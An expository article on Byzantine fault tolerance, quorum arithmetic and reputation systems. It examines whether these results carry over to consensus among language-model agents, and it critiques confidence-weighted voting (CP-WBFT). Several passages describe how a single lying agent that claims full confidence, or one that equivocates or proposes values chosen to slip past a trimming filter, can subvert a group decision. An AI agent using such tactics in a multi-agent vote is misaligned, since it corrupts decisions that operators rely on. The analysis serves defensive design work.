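# What Byzantine fault tolerance and peer-to-peer reputation systems teach about faulty language-model agents

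## Byzantine faults and the one-third bound

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses each next step, such as running a tool, sending a message or returning an answer. Developers often run several agents together, and some of these groups must reach a single decision. In an example from *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026), an operator wants to let a service account change a live system that it could previously only read. Several agents inspect the request and the evidence, and each signs a vote. The new permission takes effect once enough votes match. Any one of the agents might be malfunctioning or controlled by an attacker, and the rest must still all reach the same decision.

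Distributed computing, the study of machines that cooperate by exchanging messages, has had exact results on reaching agreement despite faulty members since 1980. The best known is the one-third bound, which says that a group of n members, of which up to f may misbehave in any way, can guarantee agreement only if n is at least 3f + 1. Later work on file-sharing networks produced a different remedy, which scores each participant by its past conduct. Researchers now apply both to language-model agents. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) studies groups of agents that exchange proposals until they settle on one value, and *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) sets a similar task and uses the one-third bound as its benchmark. Whether the older results apply to these agents depends on exactly what the results state, which is narrower than the slogan "a third may be faulty" suggests.

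### The generals

A common way to build a reliable computer is to run the same calculation on several machines and take the majority result. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, showed that three machines are not enough to survive one fault. Lamport recalled in a later note that most people had previously assumed they were. Three machines can fail because a faulty one can equivocate, which means sending conflicting messages to different recipients. Suppose three machines synchronise their clocks by exchanging readings and averaging them. A faulty machine reports 12:00 to one neighbour and 12:10 to the other. Both neighbours average correctly but end up with different times.

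Two years later the same three researchers retold the problem as a story. Lamport had noticed how much attention a puzzle about dining philosophers had attracted, and concluded that an important problem needed a good tale. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagine divisions of an army camped around an enemy city. The generals communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. A commanding general sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to the lieutenants. A solution must meet two conditions:

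- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

Without the second condition the problem would be trivial, since the lieutenants could simply agree always to retreat.

With three generals and one traitor, no method meets both conditions. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, and Lieutenant 2 tells him the commander said "retreat". If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying, the second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. But Lieutenant 1 would receive the same messages if the commander were a traitor who sent the lieutenants different orders and Lieutenant 2 reported his truthfully. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell these cases apart, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat if the commander orders him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. So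 when a traitorous commander sends them different orders, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats, which violates the first condition.

Pease and colleagues proved that the impossibility holds even with unlimited rounds of messages. Language-model agents face the same problem. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) starts from the observation that an agent cannot tell from the messages it receives which neighbours to trust.

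The impossibility result for three generals extends to larger groups. If a protocol let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could use it to cope with one traitor by each simulating f of the 3f generals. The traitor would control at most f of the simulated generals, which the protocol could handle. Since three generals cannot cope with one traitor, no such protocol exists, and coping with f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals.

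With a fourth general, the loyal generals can agree despite one traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays the order it received to the other two, and each then takes the majority of its three values. If the commander is loyal and sends "attack", each loyal lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant, so the majority is correct even though the traitor may send a false report. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay faithfully. They therefore hold the same three values, even if the commander sent conflicting orders, and reach the same decision by applying the same rule.

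The method extends to any f but takes f + 1 rounds. With seven generals, two of them traitors, the last round alone needs 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages. Lamport and colleagues also found that more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal even if they only need to agree approximately, attacking within ten minutes of one another instead of at the same moment.

### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

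Most machines that fail simply stop. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) ranks faults by how destructive they are. The least destructive is the crash fault, in which a machine follows its instructions correctly up to some point and then stops permanently. In the next most destructive kind, a machine loses some of the messages it should send or receive. The most destructive is the Byzantine fault, which is any departure from the prescribed behaviour, including lying, colluding and telling different peers different things. An honest member is one that follows the protocol.

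The distinction affects how many machines a protocol needs. Protocols that only have to survive crashes, such as Paxos and Raft, need 2f + 1 machines to tolerate f faults. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies this bound to language-model agents. It treats wrong model answers as crash faults, because they are incorrect without being hostile, and concludes that 2f + 1 agents suffice.

That classification does not fit the definition, because a crashed machine sends nothing, whereas a mistaken agent sends a wrong answer that looks like any other. However, 2f + 1 agents are enough for simple majority voting. If a trusted program collects the answers, and at most f of them are wrong, then the f + 1 matching correct answers outvote them. This depends on the trusted program and on the assumption that no more than f agents err on the same question, which is doubtful when model errors are correlated.

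### The bound as a matter of counting votes

Modern protocols usually count votes rather than relay messages as the generals do. A value wins once it has a quorum, a fixed number q of matching votes. The one-third bound also follows from the arithmetic of these votes, and *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) works out the general form.

Suppose two different values each collect q votes in a group of n. There are only n members, so at least 2q − n of them must have voted for both. An honest member votes only once. If the overlap contains even one honest member, the double victory is impossible. Up to f members may be Byzantine, so the overlap must be larger than f:

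2q − n > f

That condition pushes q up. The need to finish pushes it down. Byzantine members may refuse to vote at all, and a group that waits for them would wait forever, so the honest members must be able to form a quorum by themselves:

q ≤ n − f

Putting the largest permitted q into the first condition gives 2(n − f) − n > f, which simplifies to n > 3f. For whole numbers this is the same as n ≥ 3f + 1.

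With n = 4 and f = 1, a quorum of three satisfies both conditions. Any two quorums share at least 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 members, at most one of whom is Byzantine, and the three honest members can still form a quorum if the fourth is silent. With n = 7 and f = 2, the quorum is five. Any two quorums share at least three members, at least one of whom is honest, and the five honest members can form a quorum on their own.

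If the larger group had one fewer member, with n = 6 and f = 2, it could wait for only four votes. Two quorums of four may share just two members, and both may be Byzantine. Each can send a vote for one value to half the honest members and a vote for the other value to the rest. Raising the quorum to five would prevent this, but then two silent members could block every decision.

Tolerance also rises in steps. Groups of four, five and six all tolerate one Byzantine member, and a group needs at least seven members to tolerate two.

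The derivation assumes that a faulty member cannot alter an honest member's vote when passing it on. Malkhi and Reiter obtain n > 3f for data that carries its own proof of origin, such as a digital signature. If the members store unsigned data that a faulty member could change without detection, any two quorums must share at least 2f + 1 members so that the honest members in the overlap outnumber the faulty ones. This raises the requirement to n > 4f.

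### What signatures and timing change

The three generals fail because a lieutenant can lie about the commander's order. Lieutenants can't do this if the commander signs each order and nobody can forge the signature. If a traitorous commander sends "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to the other, they exchange the signed orders, see the contradiction, and apply the same fallback rule. Lamport and colleagues proved that the problem is solvable with signed messages for any number of traitors.

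This applies to one commander's order. When every member starts with its own value and the group must combine them, Byzantine members can still sign any values they like, so honest members need to be in the majority. This is why Lamport gives the figure of 2f + 1 for signed protocols in his note on the 1980 paper.

Signed protocols have a different weakness, which is that they need a known limit on how long a message can take. Without one, a lieutenant can't know when to stop waiting for further evidence. The internet has no such limit. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that if messages can take arbitrarily long, every deterministic protocol has some run in which it never reaches a decision, even with only one faulty machine. The other machines can't tell a slow machine from a crashed one, so the protocol can neither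 wait for it forever nor safely go on without it.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a middle ground called partial synchrony. In one version, messages may be delayed or lost at first, but after some unknown moment they arrive within a known time. Agreement becomes possible again if fewer than one-third of the participants are faulty, and this time signatures do not relax that limit.

Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of byzantine agreement for n equals 3f* (2019) gives a short proof. It divides the members into groups A, B and C, each with at most f members, and compares three situations.

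1. A and B start with the value 1, and C has crashed. A and B must eventually decide without C, and they decide 1.
2. B and C start with the value 0, and A has crashed. B and C decide 0.
3. A starts with 1 and C starts with 0, both honest, but the network delays all messages between them. B is Byzantine. Towards A it behaves as if it had started with 1, and towards C as if it had started with 0.

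A cannot tell the third situation from the first, so it decides 1, while C cannot tell it from the second, so it decides 0. Signatures would expose B only if A and C could compare what B had signed, and the network is holding back the messages they would need to do that.

The smallest groups that can tolerate f faults are therefore as follows.

| Message delays | Crash faults | Byzantine faults, signed messages | Byzantine faults, unsigned messages |
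|---|---|---|---|
| Known limit | Any number of faults | Any number for one commander's order; 2f + 1 to combine members' own values | 3f + 1 |
| Limit unknown, or holding only from some unknown moment | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| No limit | No deterministic protocol is sure to finish | No deterministic protocol is sure to finish | No deterministic protocol is sure to finish |

The middle row is the natural choice for agents that call models over the internet, because response times vary and services stall and recover. If a designer counts every late reply as a fault, the number of faults may soon exceed f.

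### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

For almost two decades these results had little effect on working systems, because the protocols were too slow or relied on known message delays for their correctness. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain why relying on known delays is dangerous. If a group expels members that respond too slowly, an attacker needs to control only one machine. The attacker can keep that machine well behaved and slow down the honest ones until the group has expelled enough of them for the attack to succeed.

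Their protocol, usually known as PBFT, keeps copies of a service on different machines, called replicas, and makes all honest replicas carry out the same requests in the same order. One replica, the primary, receives a client's request, gives it a sequence number and sends this proposal to the others. The replicas then send one another confirmations of the proposal they received. Once a replica has the proposal and 2f matching confirmations from others, no different request can gain the same support for that number, by the overlap argument above. The replica announces that it has this support in a further round, and carries out the request after collecting 2f + 1 such announcements. The further round ensures that the order already fixed survives if the primary fails and a new one takes over. The client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have returned it, since at least one of those must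 be honest.

In Castro and Liskov's protocol, honest replicas never carry out requests in conflicting orders, however slow the network is. Timing affects only whether the system makes progress, which the protocol guarantees as long as delays do not keep growing indefinitely.

They tested the protocol on a replicated network file system, which took 3% longer than the standard version to complete a benchmark. This figure slightly understates the slowdown from replication, because the standard system saved changes to disk before replying, while the replicated one relied on the copies held by other machines. The replicated system was 26% slower than the same code without replication. Even so, real services could tolerate that slowdown.

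Castro and Liskov's protocol depends on two conditions that matter a good deal for language models. First, the service must be deterministic, so that honest replicas given the same request in the same state return identical results. Agents that answer in free text do not meet this condition. Second, Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently, and to make that plausible they recommend that replicas have different software, operating systems, passwords and administrators. They write that the protocol "cannot mask a software error that occurs at all replicas".

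### What the theorems guarantee

A protocol that solves this problem has three properties if at most f members are Byzantine and the timing assumption holds. Agreement means that no two honest members decide differently. Liveness means that the group eventually decides. Validity ties the decision to something outside the voting, and it has several definitions in the literature.

Dwork and colleagues mostly use a version called strong unanimity, in which, if all members start with the same value, that value must be the decision. In a Byzantine setting, only the honest members' starting values count. A weaker version applies this rule only when nobody is faulty. The University of Rochester's *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus*, a set of lecture slides, uses a version in which some correct member must have proposed the chosen value. A protocol can also require external validity, meaning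 that a value is eligible only if it passes a test, such as a check that a payment does not overdraw an account.

Strong unanimity constrains the decision only when all honest agents start with the same value. If three honest agents and one Byzantine agent vote on a proposed change, and the honest ones start with "approve", "approve" and "reject", either outcome is consistent with the theorem. With more than two options, strong unanimity even permits a decision that no honest agent favoured at the start.

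None of these properties concerns truth, except to the extent that an external test supplies it. In 1982, Lamport and colleagues wanted to ensure that a few traitors could not make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but said this was hard to formalise because it would require defining a bad plan. They settled for a majority vote among the generals' opinions. A few traitors can then change the outcome only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case, they argued, neither option could be called bad. This is reasonable if loyal generals are mostly good judges, but the vote gives no protection if most of them have misread the enemy.

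They make the same point about real machines. If a radar feeds meaningless readings into a missile-defence computer, a Byzantine agreement protocol ensures only that all the honest processors work from the same meaningless readings. It can do no more because the theory assumes that an honest processor given the right input produces the right output. That is a mild assumption for a processor adding numbers, but when a language model judges whether a change is safe, most of the difficulty lies in getting from the right input to the right output. He and Yu use the term epistemic fault for a wrong judgement by an agent that follows the protocol perfectly. In their example, no agent is Byzantine and each votes once, on time and with a valid signature, yet the group approves a change that breaches the system's security boundary.

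The classical theorems already allow for collusion, though people sometimes treat it as a new danger that agents bring. Lamport and colleagues let traitors forge one another's signatures, and Castro and Liskov's adversary can coordinate all the faulty replicas and slow down the honest ones. Agents that conspire count towards f like any other faulty agents, and the guarantees hold as long as the total is no more than f.

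The guarantees therefore depend on f, which the protocol takes as given and cannot measure. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) objects that the number of compromised agents can change during operation, for instance when a malicious prompt spreads from one agent to the next. This is a problem only if the total exceeds f, the maximum number of faults the protocol tolerates, because the theorems guarantee nothing beyond that point. The survey also mistakenly describes classical fault tolerance as depending on detecting faulty members. Pease and colleagues point out that their algorithm need not reveal who is faulty, and PBFT never has to expel anyone. These protocols handle a member that turns Byzantine gradually and undetected like any other fault.

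### Open networks and reputation

All of this assumes a closed group. In PBFT every replica knows the others' public keys beforehand, and someone has chosen the members and has reason to believe that at most f of them will fail. Nobody has reason to believe this about an open network, where strangers come and go. One party can also create as many identities as it likes, which is called a Sybil attack, and so push the share of faulty members past any fraction. The file-sharing networks of the early 2000s were open, and their designers turned to a second tradition, reputation systems. They let participants rate one another and used the ratings to compute a reputation score, a number based on a participant's past conduct that helps others decide whom to deal with. The classic example is EigenTrust, which weights each rating by the rater's own reputation. Such a system works without a known f,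 but it relies on past conduct being a fair guide to future conduct, and it does not guarantee that honest members will never decide differently.

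## The view that language-model agents can exceed the one-third bound

The machines in the classical theorems pass values along without understanding them, so they cannot tell from a message's content whether its sender is faulty. Language-model agents can send reasons with their answers, and an agent can work through the problem itself and reject a bad answer. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, argue that this ability makes groups of such agents far more tolerant of faults than older systems. They report groups of seven that reach the right answer with six faulty members, where the one-third bound allows two.

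This view rests on a serious argument. Classical protocols give every member one vote because they cannot tell a good member from a bad one. If a message carries evidence of its own quality, equal votes discard that evidence. One agent with a sound calculation should then be able to prevail over six with a faulty one, especially on problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find.

### The pilot study

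Zheng and colleagues first ran a pilot study with seven agents in several network shapes: a chain, a tree, a star, a random network, a layered network and a complete graph, in which every agent exchanges messages with every other. They used ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, and ten from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. One of these asks how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. The agents answered, read their neighbours' answers and revised their own over several rounds.

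For comparison, the researchers tested groups of "traditional agents", which never changed the answers they were given. These groups got every question right with two faulty members, or three in the complete graph, and every question wrong with more faults than they could tolerate.

The language-model groups did much better with six faulty members out of seven. They got seven to nine of the ten GSM8K questions right in every network shape. The shape mattered more on XSTest, where groups got eight or nine right in the complete graph, the layered network and the star with the good agent at its centre, but only one to three in the other shapes. The individual agents' average accuracy rose in every shape on both tasks. It rose from 34% to 94% on XSTest in the star with the good agent at its centre.

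Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the agents' "stronger skepticism when processing erroneous message flows". The XSTest results are their best evidence, because most agents started with a wrong answer and would have become less accurate by following the majority. But all ten XSTest questions in the pilot were harmless, so the right response was always to help. A group that grew less cautious with each round and answered everything, including dangerous requests, would have scored the same. Each task also had only ten questions, so the difference between 80% and 90% is one question.

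### How CP-WBFT works

The pilot agents did not express their doubts as numbers that a protocol could use, so Zheng and colleagues designed CP-WBFT (confidence probing-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance), which attaches a confidence value between 0 and 1 to every answer. They obtain this value in one of two ways.

One method is to prompt the agent to give its answer followed by its confidence. The prompt defines each confidence range, from "very uncertain" below 0.2 to "very high confidence" above 0.8.

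The other is to read the value from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it produces text. For each answer, Zheng and colleagues average the hidden states at one layer over all the words of the answer and compress the result to 256 numbers. A small classifier, called a probe, uses these to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. They trained the probes on answers already labelled right or wrong. The best probes correctly classified 84% to 95% of new answers from the two main tasks.

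Once every answer has a confidence value, each agent compares its own with those of its neighbours and adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident. The group then chooses among the answers that remain. If A_r is the set of agents that now hold answer r, and C_i is the confidence of agent i, the score of r is the average confidence of its supporters:

score(r) = (1 / |A_r|) × Σ C_i, summed over the agents i in A_r

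The answer with the highest score wins, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a GSM8K question about a carnival with nine rides. David buys a $30 bracelet that covers all of them, while Dasha pays for each ride with two $2 tickets, and the question is how much David saves. Six weak agents answer 18, each with a confidence of 0.005 according to the probe. One strong agent correctly answers 6, with a confidence of 0.656. The method compares the average confidence for each answer, so it selects 6.

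### Results with six weak agents out of seven

The main experiment again used ten questions per task, with one strong agent and six weak ones. The table gives the percentage of individual agents with the right answer before and after the exchange. For prompted confidence, it also gives the percentage of questions the group got right. With the hidden-state probe, the group got every question right in every network.

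| Network | Prompted, GSM8K: agents right | Group right | Prompted, XSTest: agents right | Group right | Hidden-state probe, either task: agents right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 70.0 → 90.0 | 90 | 25.7 → 30.0 | 30 | 14.3 → 100 |
| Star, strong agent at centre | 61.4 → 100 | 100 | 21.4 → 42.9 | 30 | 14.3 → 100 |
| Random | 64.3 → 91.4 | 100 | 24.3 → 22.9 | 30 | 14.3 → 57.1 |
| Layered | 65.7 → 78.6 | 90 | 30.0 → 35.7 | 30 | 14.3 → 57.1 |
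| Tree | 58.6 → 72.9 | 100 | 20.0 → 8.6 | 20 | 14.3 → 57.1 |
| Chain | 70.0 → 81.4 | 100 | 31.4 → 31.4 | 40 | 14.3 → 42.9 |
| Star, weak agent at centre | 67.1 → 68.6 | 90 | 17.1 → 4.3 | 20 | 14.3 → 28.6 |

Most of the supposedly faulty agents were right to begin with on GSM8K, which weakens the evidence from prompted confidence's apparent success there. Even in the tree, where starting accuracy was lowest, it was 58.6%, or an average of 4.1 right answers per question from seven agents. If the strong agent was always right, the six weak agents averaged 3.1 right answers, so they were right just over half the time.

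On XSTest, the weak agents did get most questions wrong, and prompted confidence failed. Groups got only 20% to 40% of the questions right, and in three networks the exchange made individual agents less accurate. In the star with a weak agent at its centre, only 3 of the 70 final answers were right, so the strong agent must have ended up wrong on at least seven of the ten questions.

The pilot used the same models and XSTest questions without confidence values, and did better in the well-connected networks. In the complete graph, groups got eight questions right in the pilot and three with prompted confidence. In both the layered network and the star with the strong agent at its centre, the number fell from nine to three. So the method lost much of the advantage that had inspired it. A likely reason is that an agent following the adoption rule compares two numbers, whereas the pilot agents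 could consider their neighbours' answers.

The confidence score also meant something different on XSTest, where the prompt asked how confident the agent was that it *should* answer the question. An agent certain that a request was dangerous ought therefore to have reported a value near 0. This should have favoured agents that were willing to help, and helping was correct on all ten questions, but the groups still did badly.

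The perfect group scores with the hidden-state probe need a different explanation. The starting accuracy was always 14.3%, or one agent in seven, because Zheng and colleagues had chosen questions that separated the two models. For a further test on commonsense questions, they state that they chose questions the strong model got right and the weak one got wrong. In the carnival example, the six weak agents also gave the same answer with the same confidence, so their average confidence was the same as that of a single weak agent. The outcome then depends on whether the probe scores the right answer higher than the wrong one, which its training prepared it to do. Adding more copies of the weak model doesn't change this, so it is unsurprising that the group also got every question right when 14 of 15 agents were weak.

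The final accuracy of the individual agents fits this account, since it equals the share of the group made up of the strong agent and its direct neighbours. In a chain, that is at most three of the seven agents. In the star with a weak centre, it is two, so the group result counts as right although five agents still hold the wrong answer.

The labels used to train the probe are also information from outside the group. They work like an external check done in advance, and an operator without labelled answers for a task cannot train a probe on it. The hidden-state results are therefore weak evidence that agents rescue one another by doubting what they read. The gap between the two halves of the table also does not measure how much better the probe is than asking, because the hidden-state runs used different models and questions.

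### Weak agents and Byzantine agents

The agents that Zheng and colleagues call malicious were ordinary, weaker models with no instructions to lie, collude or send different answers to different neighbours. In the pilot and the prompted runs, the strong agent was GPT-4o-mini and the "malicious" ones were GPT-3.5-turbo, all with the same instructions to be a helpful assistant. In the hidden-state runs, the strong model was Llama 3.1 8B and the weak one was Llama 3 8B.

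A weak agent follows the protocol but gets the answer wrong, which is an epistemic fault. A Byzantine agent departs from the protocol, and the theorems assume it does so in the most damaging way possible. Lamport and colleagues write that "the traitors may do anything they wish", and require the loyal generals to agree regardless. The difference matters because a weak agent's mistakes often show, for example through gaps in its reasoning or low confidence, while a Byzantine agent can imitate the reasoning and confidence of a strong one.

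Other work on language-model agents distinguishes agents that make mistakes from adversarial ones. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) assume that Byzantine agents may collude, send conflicting answers and give one another full marks. They also assume that most agents are honest, though honest agents may answer poorly. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* calls both groups "Byzantine" but distinguishes faulty agents, which follow the protocol but make errors, from adversarial agents, which do not follow it.

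By the classical definition, the experiments with six "malicious" agents had no Byzantine members (f = 0), because all seven agents followed the protocol. The one-third bound therefore did not limit the group.

Counting the weak models as Byzantine would not make these runs a test of the theorem either. Only one honest agent would remain, and any decision it made would satisfy agreement because there would be no other honest agent to disagree with. The classical problem is hard because one protocol must work for every number of traitors up to f, including cases where several honest members remain and a traitor can lead them to different decisions.

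The results for the traditional agents in the pilot show that its set-up was far from the classical problem. In the complete graph, these agents got every question right with three faulty members out of seven, which exceeds the one-third bound, without judging the content of any message. Four right answers out of seven are a majority, which is enough when no member sends different answers to different members. Zheng and colleagues measured whether the group ended with the right answer, whereas the theorem concerns whether honest members can be certain of ending with the same answer, whatever the others do.

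### One liar against six honest agents

CP-WBFT is less tolerant of lying than the protocols it is meant to improve on. Suppose six honest agents in a complete graph give the right answer with a confidence of 0.9, and one liar gives a wrong answer and reports a confidence of 1.0. After a single exchange, every honest agent adopts the wrong answer because the liar reported more confidence than it did.

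Removing the adoption step does not help. The right answer then scores (6 × 0.9) / 6 = 0.9 and the wrong answer scores 1.0, so the liar still wins. Six hundred honest agents would also lose, because their average would still be 0.9. The honest side can win only if all its members report exactly 1.0, which ties the scores, and the tie is then broken by the number of supporters. If one of the six reports 0.99, their average falls to about 0.998 and the liar wins again. Simple majority voting would have given the right answer by six votes to one. When *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* put one such liar in a group of seven, average accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 69.0% to 14.3%.

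Adding the confidence values instead of averaging them would defeat this liar, by 5.4 to 1.0, but it would also give up the method's purpose. In another of Zheng and colleagues' illustrations, two agents support one answer with confidences of 0.40 and 0.60, and a third supports a different answer with 0.80. Averaging selects the third agent's answer, by 0.80 to 0.50, while adding selects the pair's, by 1.00 to 0.80.

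No formula based only on reported confidence and the number of supporters can avoid this trade-off. A liar opposed by six correct agents can report the same confidence as a strong agent opposed by six wrong ones, so any such formula that lets the strong agent prevail must also let the liar prevail. Telling them apart requires some test of the answer itself. Zheng and colleagues originally argued that agents would provide this test by reading and doubting answers, but the adoption rule leaves it out. Reading confidence from hidden states would stop an agent from inventing a number, but only if the operator runs every model and can trust the readings. The operator has no such access to an agent that an attacker controls.

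### Groups with uneven but cooperative members

The theorem therefore still holds. The experiments apply to a different and quite common situation, in which one operator runs several models of unequal ability and none is hostile. Majority voting works badly for such a group when most of its members share a weakness. The hidden-state runs show that a group can instead follow its one competent member if the confidence signal is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Prompted confidence did not meet that condition on XSTest, so an operator would have to test the signal on each kind of task before relying on it.

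Even then, confidence weighting helps only if the operator doesn't know which member is competent. In the hidden-state runs the strong model was right on every question, so an operator could have asked it alone and not run the other six. Confidence weighting would justify running the whole group if its members were strong on different questions, such as one at arithmetic and another at law. Zheng and colleagues did not test such a group, since they chose questions on which the same model would do better each time.

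## The view that classical filtering protocols carry over

CP-WBFT fails against a single lying agent because it lets each sender state how much its own answer should be trusted. Other researchers keep the classical definition of a Byzantine agent and change how honest agents handle the messages they receive. Their method comes from control engineering, where networks of sensors or robots must agree on a number. Each honest member discards the most suspicious inputs and combines the rest. It needs to know only how many of its neighbours might be faulty, not which ones.

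### Trimming

Suppose four thermometers must agree on one temperature, and one of them may be Byzantine. The three honest ones read 20, 22 and 26 degrees. The Byzantine one equivocates, sending 100 to the first two and 0 to the third. Each honest thermometer drops the highest and lowest of the four values it has and averages the other two. The first two drop 100 and 20 and get 24. The third drops 26 and 0 and gets 21. The honest values were 6 degrees apart and are now 3 apart, and further rounds keep narrowing the gap.

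In the general rule, F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any one agent may have. If every agent is linked to every other, F equals f. Each agent drops the F highest and F lowest values and combines the rest. A Byzantine value above every honest value must be among the F highest, and one below every honest value must be among the F lowest, so any Byzantine value that remains lies between honest ones.

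LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, set two conditions for success. The honest members' values must converge, and they must always stay within the range of those members' starting values. The second condition is a form of validity suited to numbers. If honest sensors give similar readings, any value between those readings is a reasonable estimate.

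Trimming can fail when agents hear from only some of the others. Suppose six agents are arranged in two triangles, each agent is also linked to one partner in the other triangle, and F is 1. One triangle starts with the value 0 and the other with 10. An agent in the first triangle holds 0 and hears 0, 0 and 10, so it drops the 10 and stays at 0. The agents in the second triangle stay at 10 for the same reason. The two triangles never agree, even though no agent is faulty. This network is well connected by the usual measure, since removing any two agents would leave the rest connected. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) concludes more generally that high connectivity does not guarantee that trimming will succeed.

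LeBlanc and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups with no members in common, at least one group has a member with r or more links to agents outside its own group. The two triangles are only 1-robust. In a fully linked network of seven agents, the smaller of two groups has at most three members, each with at least four links out, so the network is 4-robust. According to Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, no network of seven does better, and reaching this level takes at least 18 of the 21 possible links, so a designer can leave out at most three.

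*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) reports that trimming always succeeds against Byzantine neighbours in a (2F + 1)-robust network but fails in some 2F-robust networks. This condition is stricter than some networks need. A fully connected group of seven meets it only for F = 1, but trimming there can tolerate two Byzantine members, as the one-third bound allows. If each faulty member must send the same message to all its neighbours, the same group can tolerate three.

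### Agents that agree on a number

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* applies trimming almost unchanged to language models. Fifteen honest agents, all running a three-billion-parameter Llama model, had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Byzantine agents tried to prevent agreement, some by proposing high numbers and others low ones. In the filtered version, the system removed the extreme proposals before the honest agents saw them. Each honest agent then chose its next number freely.

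Without the filter, the agents often failed to agree even when the number of Byzantine agents was well below the one-third bound. In one set of trials with two Byzantine agents among 17, they agreed in one trial out of ten without the filter and in all ten with it. The filter also worked when the researchers set it for six Byzantine agents and the group contained four, two or none, so an operator needs to know only an upper limit on their number. With no Byzantine agents, the unfiltered group agreed in six trials out of ten and the filtered group in all ten, so the filter also corrected failures that Byzantine agents had not caused.

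The filter kept working even when the Byzantine agents exceeded the one-third bound. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that some attack must succeed above that bound. These attackers proposed values near the ends of the range, which trimming removes. An attacker that proposed numbers from among the honest values could have evaded the filter. The convergence proofs also assume that each agent computes its next value by a fixed formula, but here a model chose the value. The high success rates are therefore evidence about these agents, not a guarantee of convergence.

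This game had no right or wrong number, but most tasks that people give to language models have better and worse answers. Those answers are usually in words, so there is no highest or lowest value to trim.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

One way round this is to score the answers and trim by score. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a method of this kind called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC). It works as follows:

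1. Each agent answers the question.
2. Each agent sends its answer to its neighbours.
3. Each agent gives every answer it received, and its own, a score between 0 and 1. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem itself before judging. The agent ignores any confidence the sender claims.
4. Among the neighbours whose answers scored below its own, each agent drops the lowest-scoring ones, up to F of them.
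5. The model reads its own answer and the surviving ones, ranked by score, and writes a new answer. The prompt tells it to prefer high-scoring answers but to keep its own if it believes that one is correct.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for T rounds.

The network must be (F + 1)-robust, which is less than classical trimming requires against equivocating neighbours. The requirement is weaker because, in step 4, an agent never drops an answer it scores above its own. Suppose one part of the network holds poor answers and the rest holds good ones. An agent in the poor part with F + 1 neighbours outside that part has at least one honest neighbour among them, because at most F are Byzantine. If the agent scores that neighbour's good answer above its own, the answer survives and can spread. Classical trimming may cut good values along with bad ones, so it needs more links.

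With n agents and T rounds, the method takes n(1 + 2T) model calls, because each agent makes one call for its first answer and then two per round, one to score and one to refine. Seven agents and three rounds need 7 × (1 + 6) = 49 calls, while a simple vote needs seven. The formula counts an agent's scoring in each round as one call, but the published prompt covers only one answer at a time. If each answer takes its own call, a fully linked group of seven needs 7 × (1 + 3 × 8) = 175 calls over three rounds.

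The researchers compared SAC with CP-WBFT in groups of seven. Four honest agents ran a strong model, two honest agents ran a weak one, and one Byzantine agent claimed a confidence of 1.0 for everything it sent. F was 3, and the agents exchanged answers for six rounds. One comparison, on HMMT mathematics competition problems, instead used four honest and three Byzantine agents. The table gives percentages for fully linked groups. The individual figures average over all seven agents, including the Byzantine ones.

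| Test | Strong and weak models | Individual accuracy, CP-WBFT | Individual accuracy, SAC | Honest majority right, CP-WBFT | Honest majority right, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.6 → 45.5 | 55.7 → 62.1 | 47.2 | 74.6 |
| Five commonsense tests | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.7 → 34.7 | 46.9 → 48.9 | 38.2 | 56.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B | 61.9 → 0.0 | 61.4 → 58.6 | 0.0 | 76.7 |
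| HMMT-25, three Byzantine agents | GPT-5.6 Sol, no weak agents | 57.1 → 5.7 | 57.1 → 53.3 | 10.0 | 93.3 |

SAC wins every comparison by a wide margin. But the attack was a false claim of full confidence, which CP-WBFT cannot withstand and SAC is designed to ignore, so CP-WBFT was a weak baseline.

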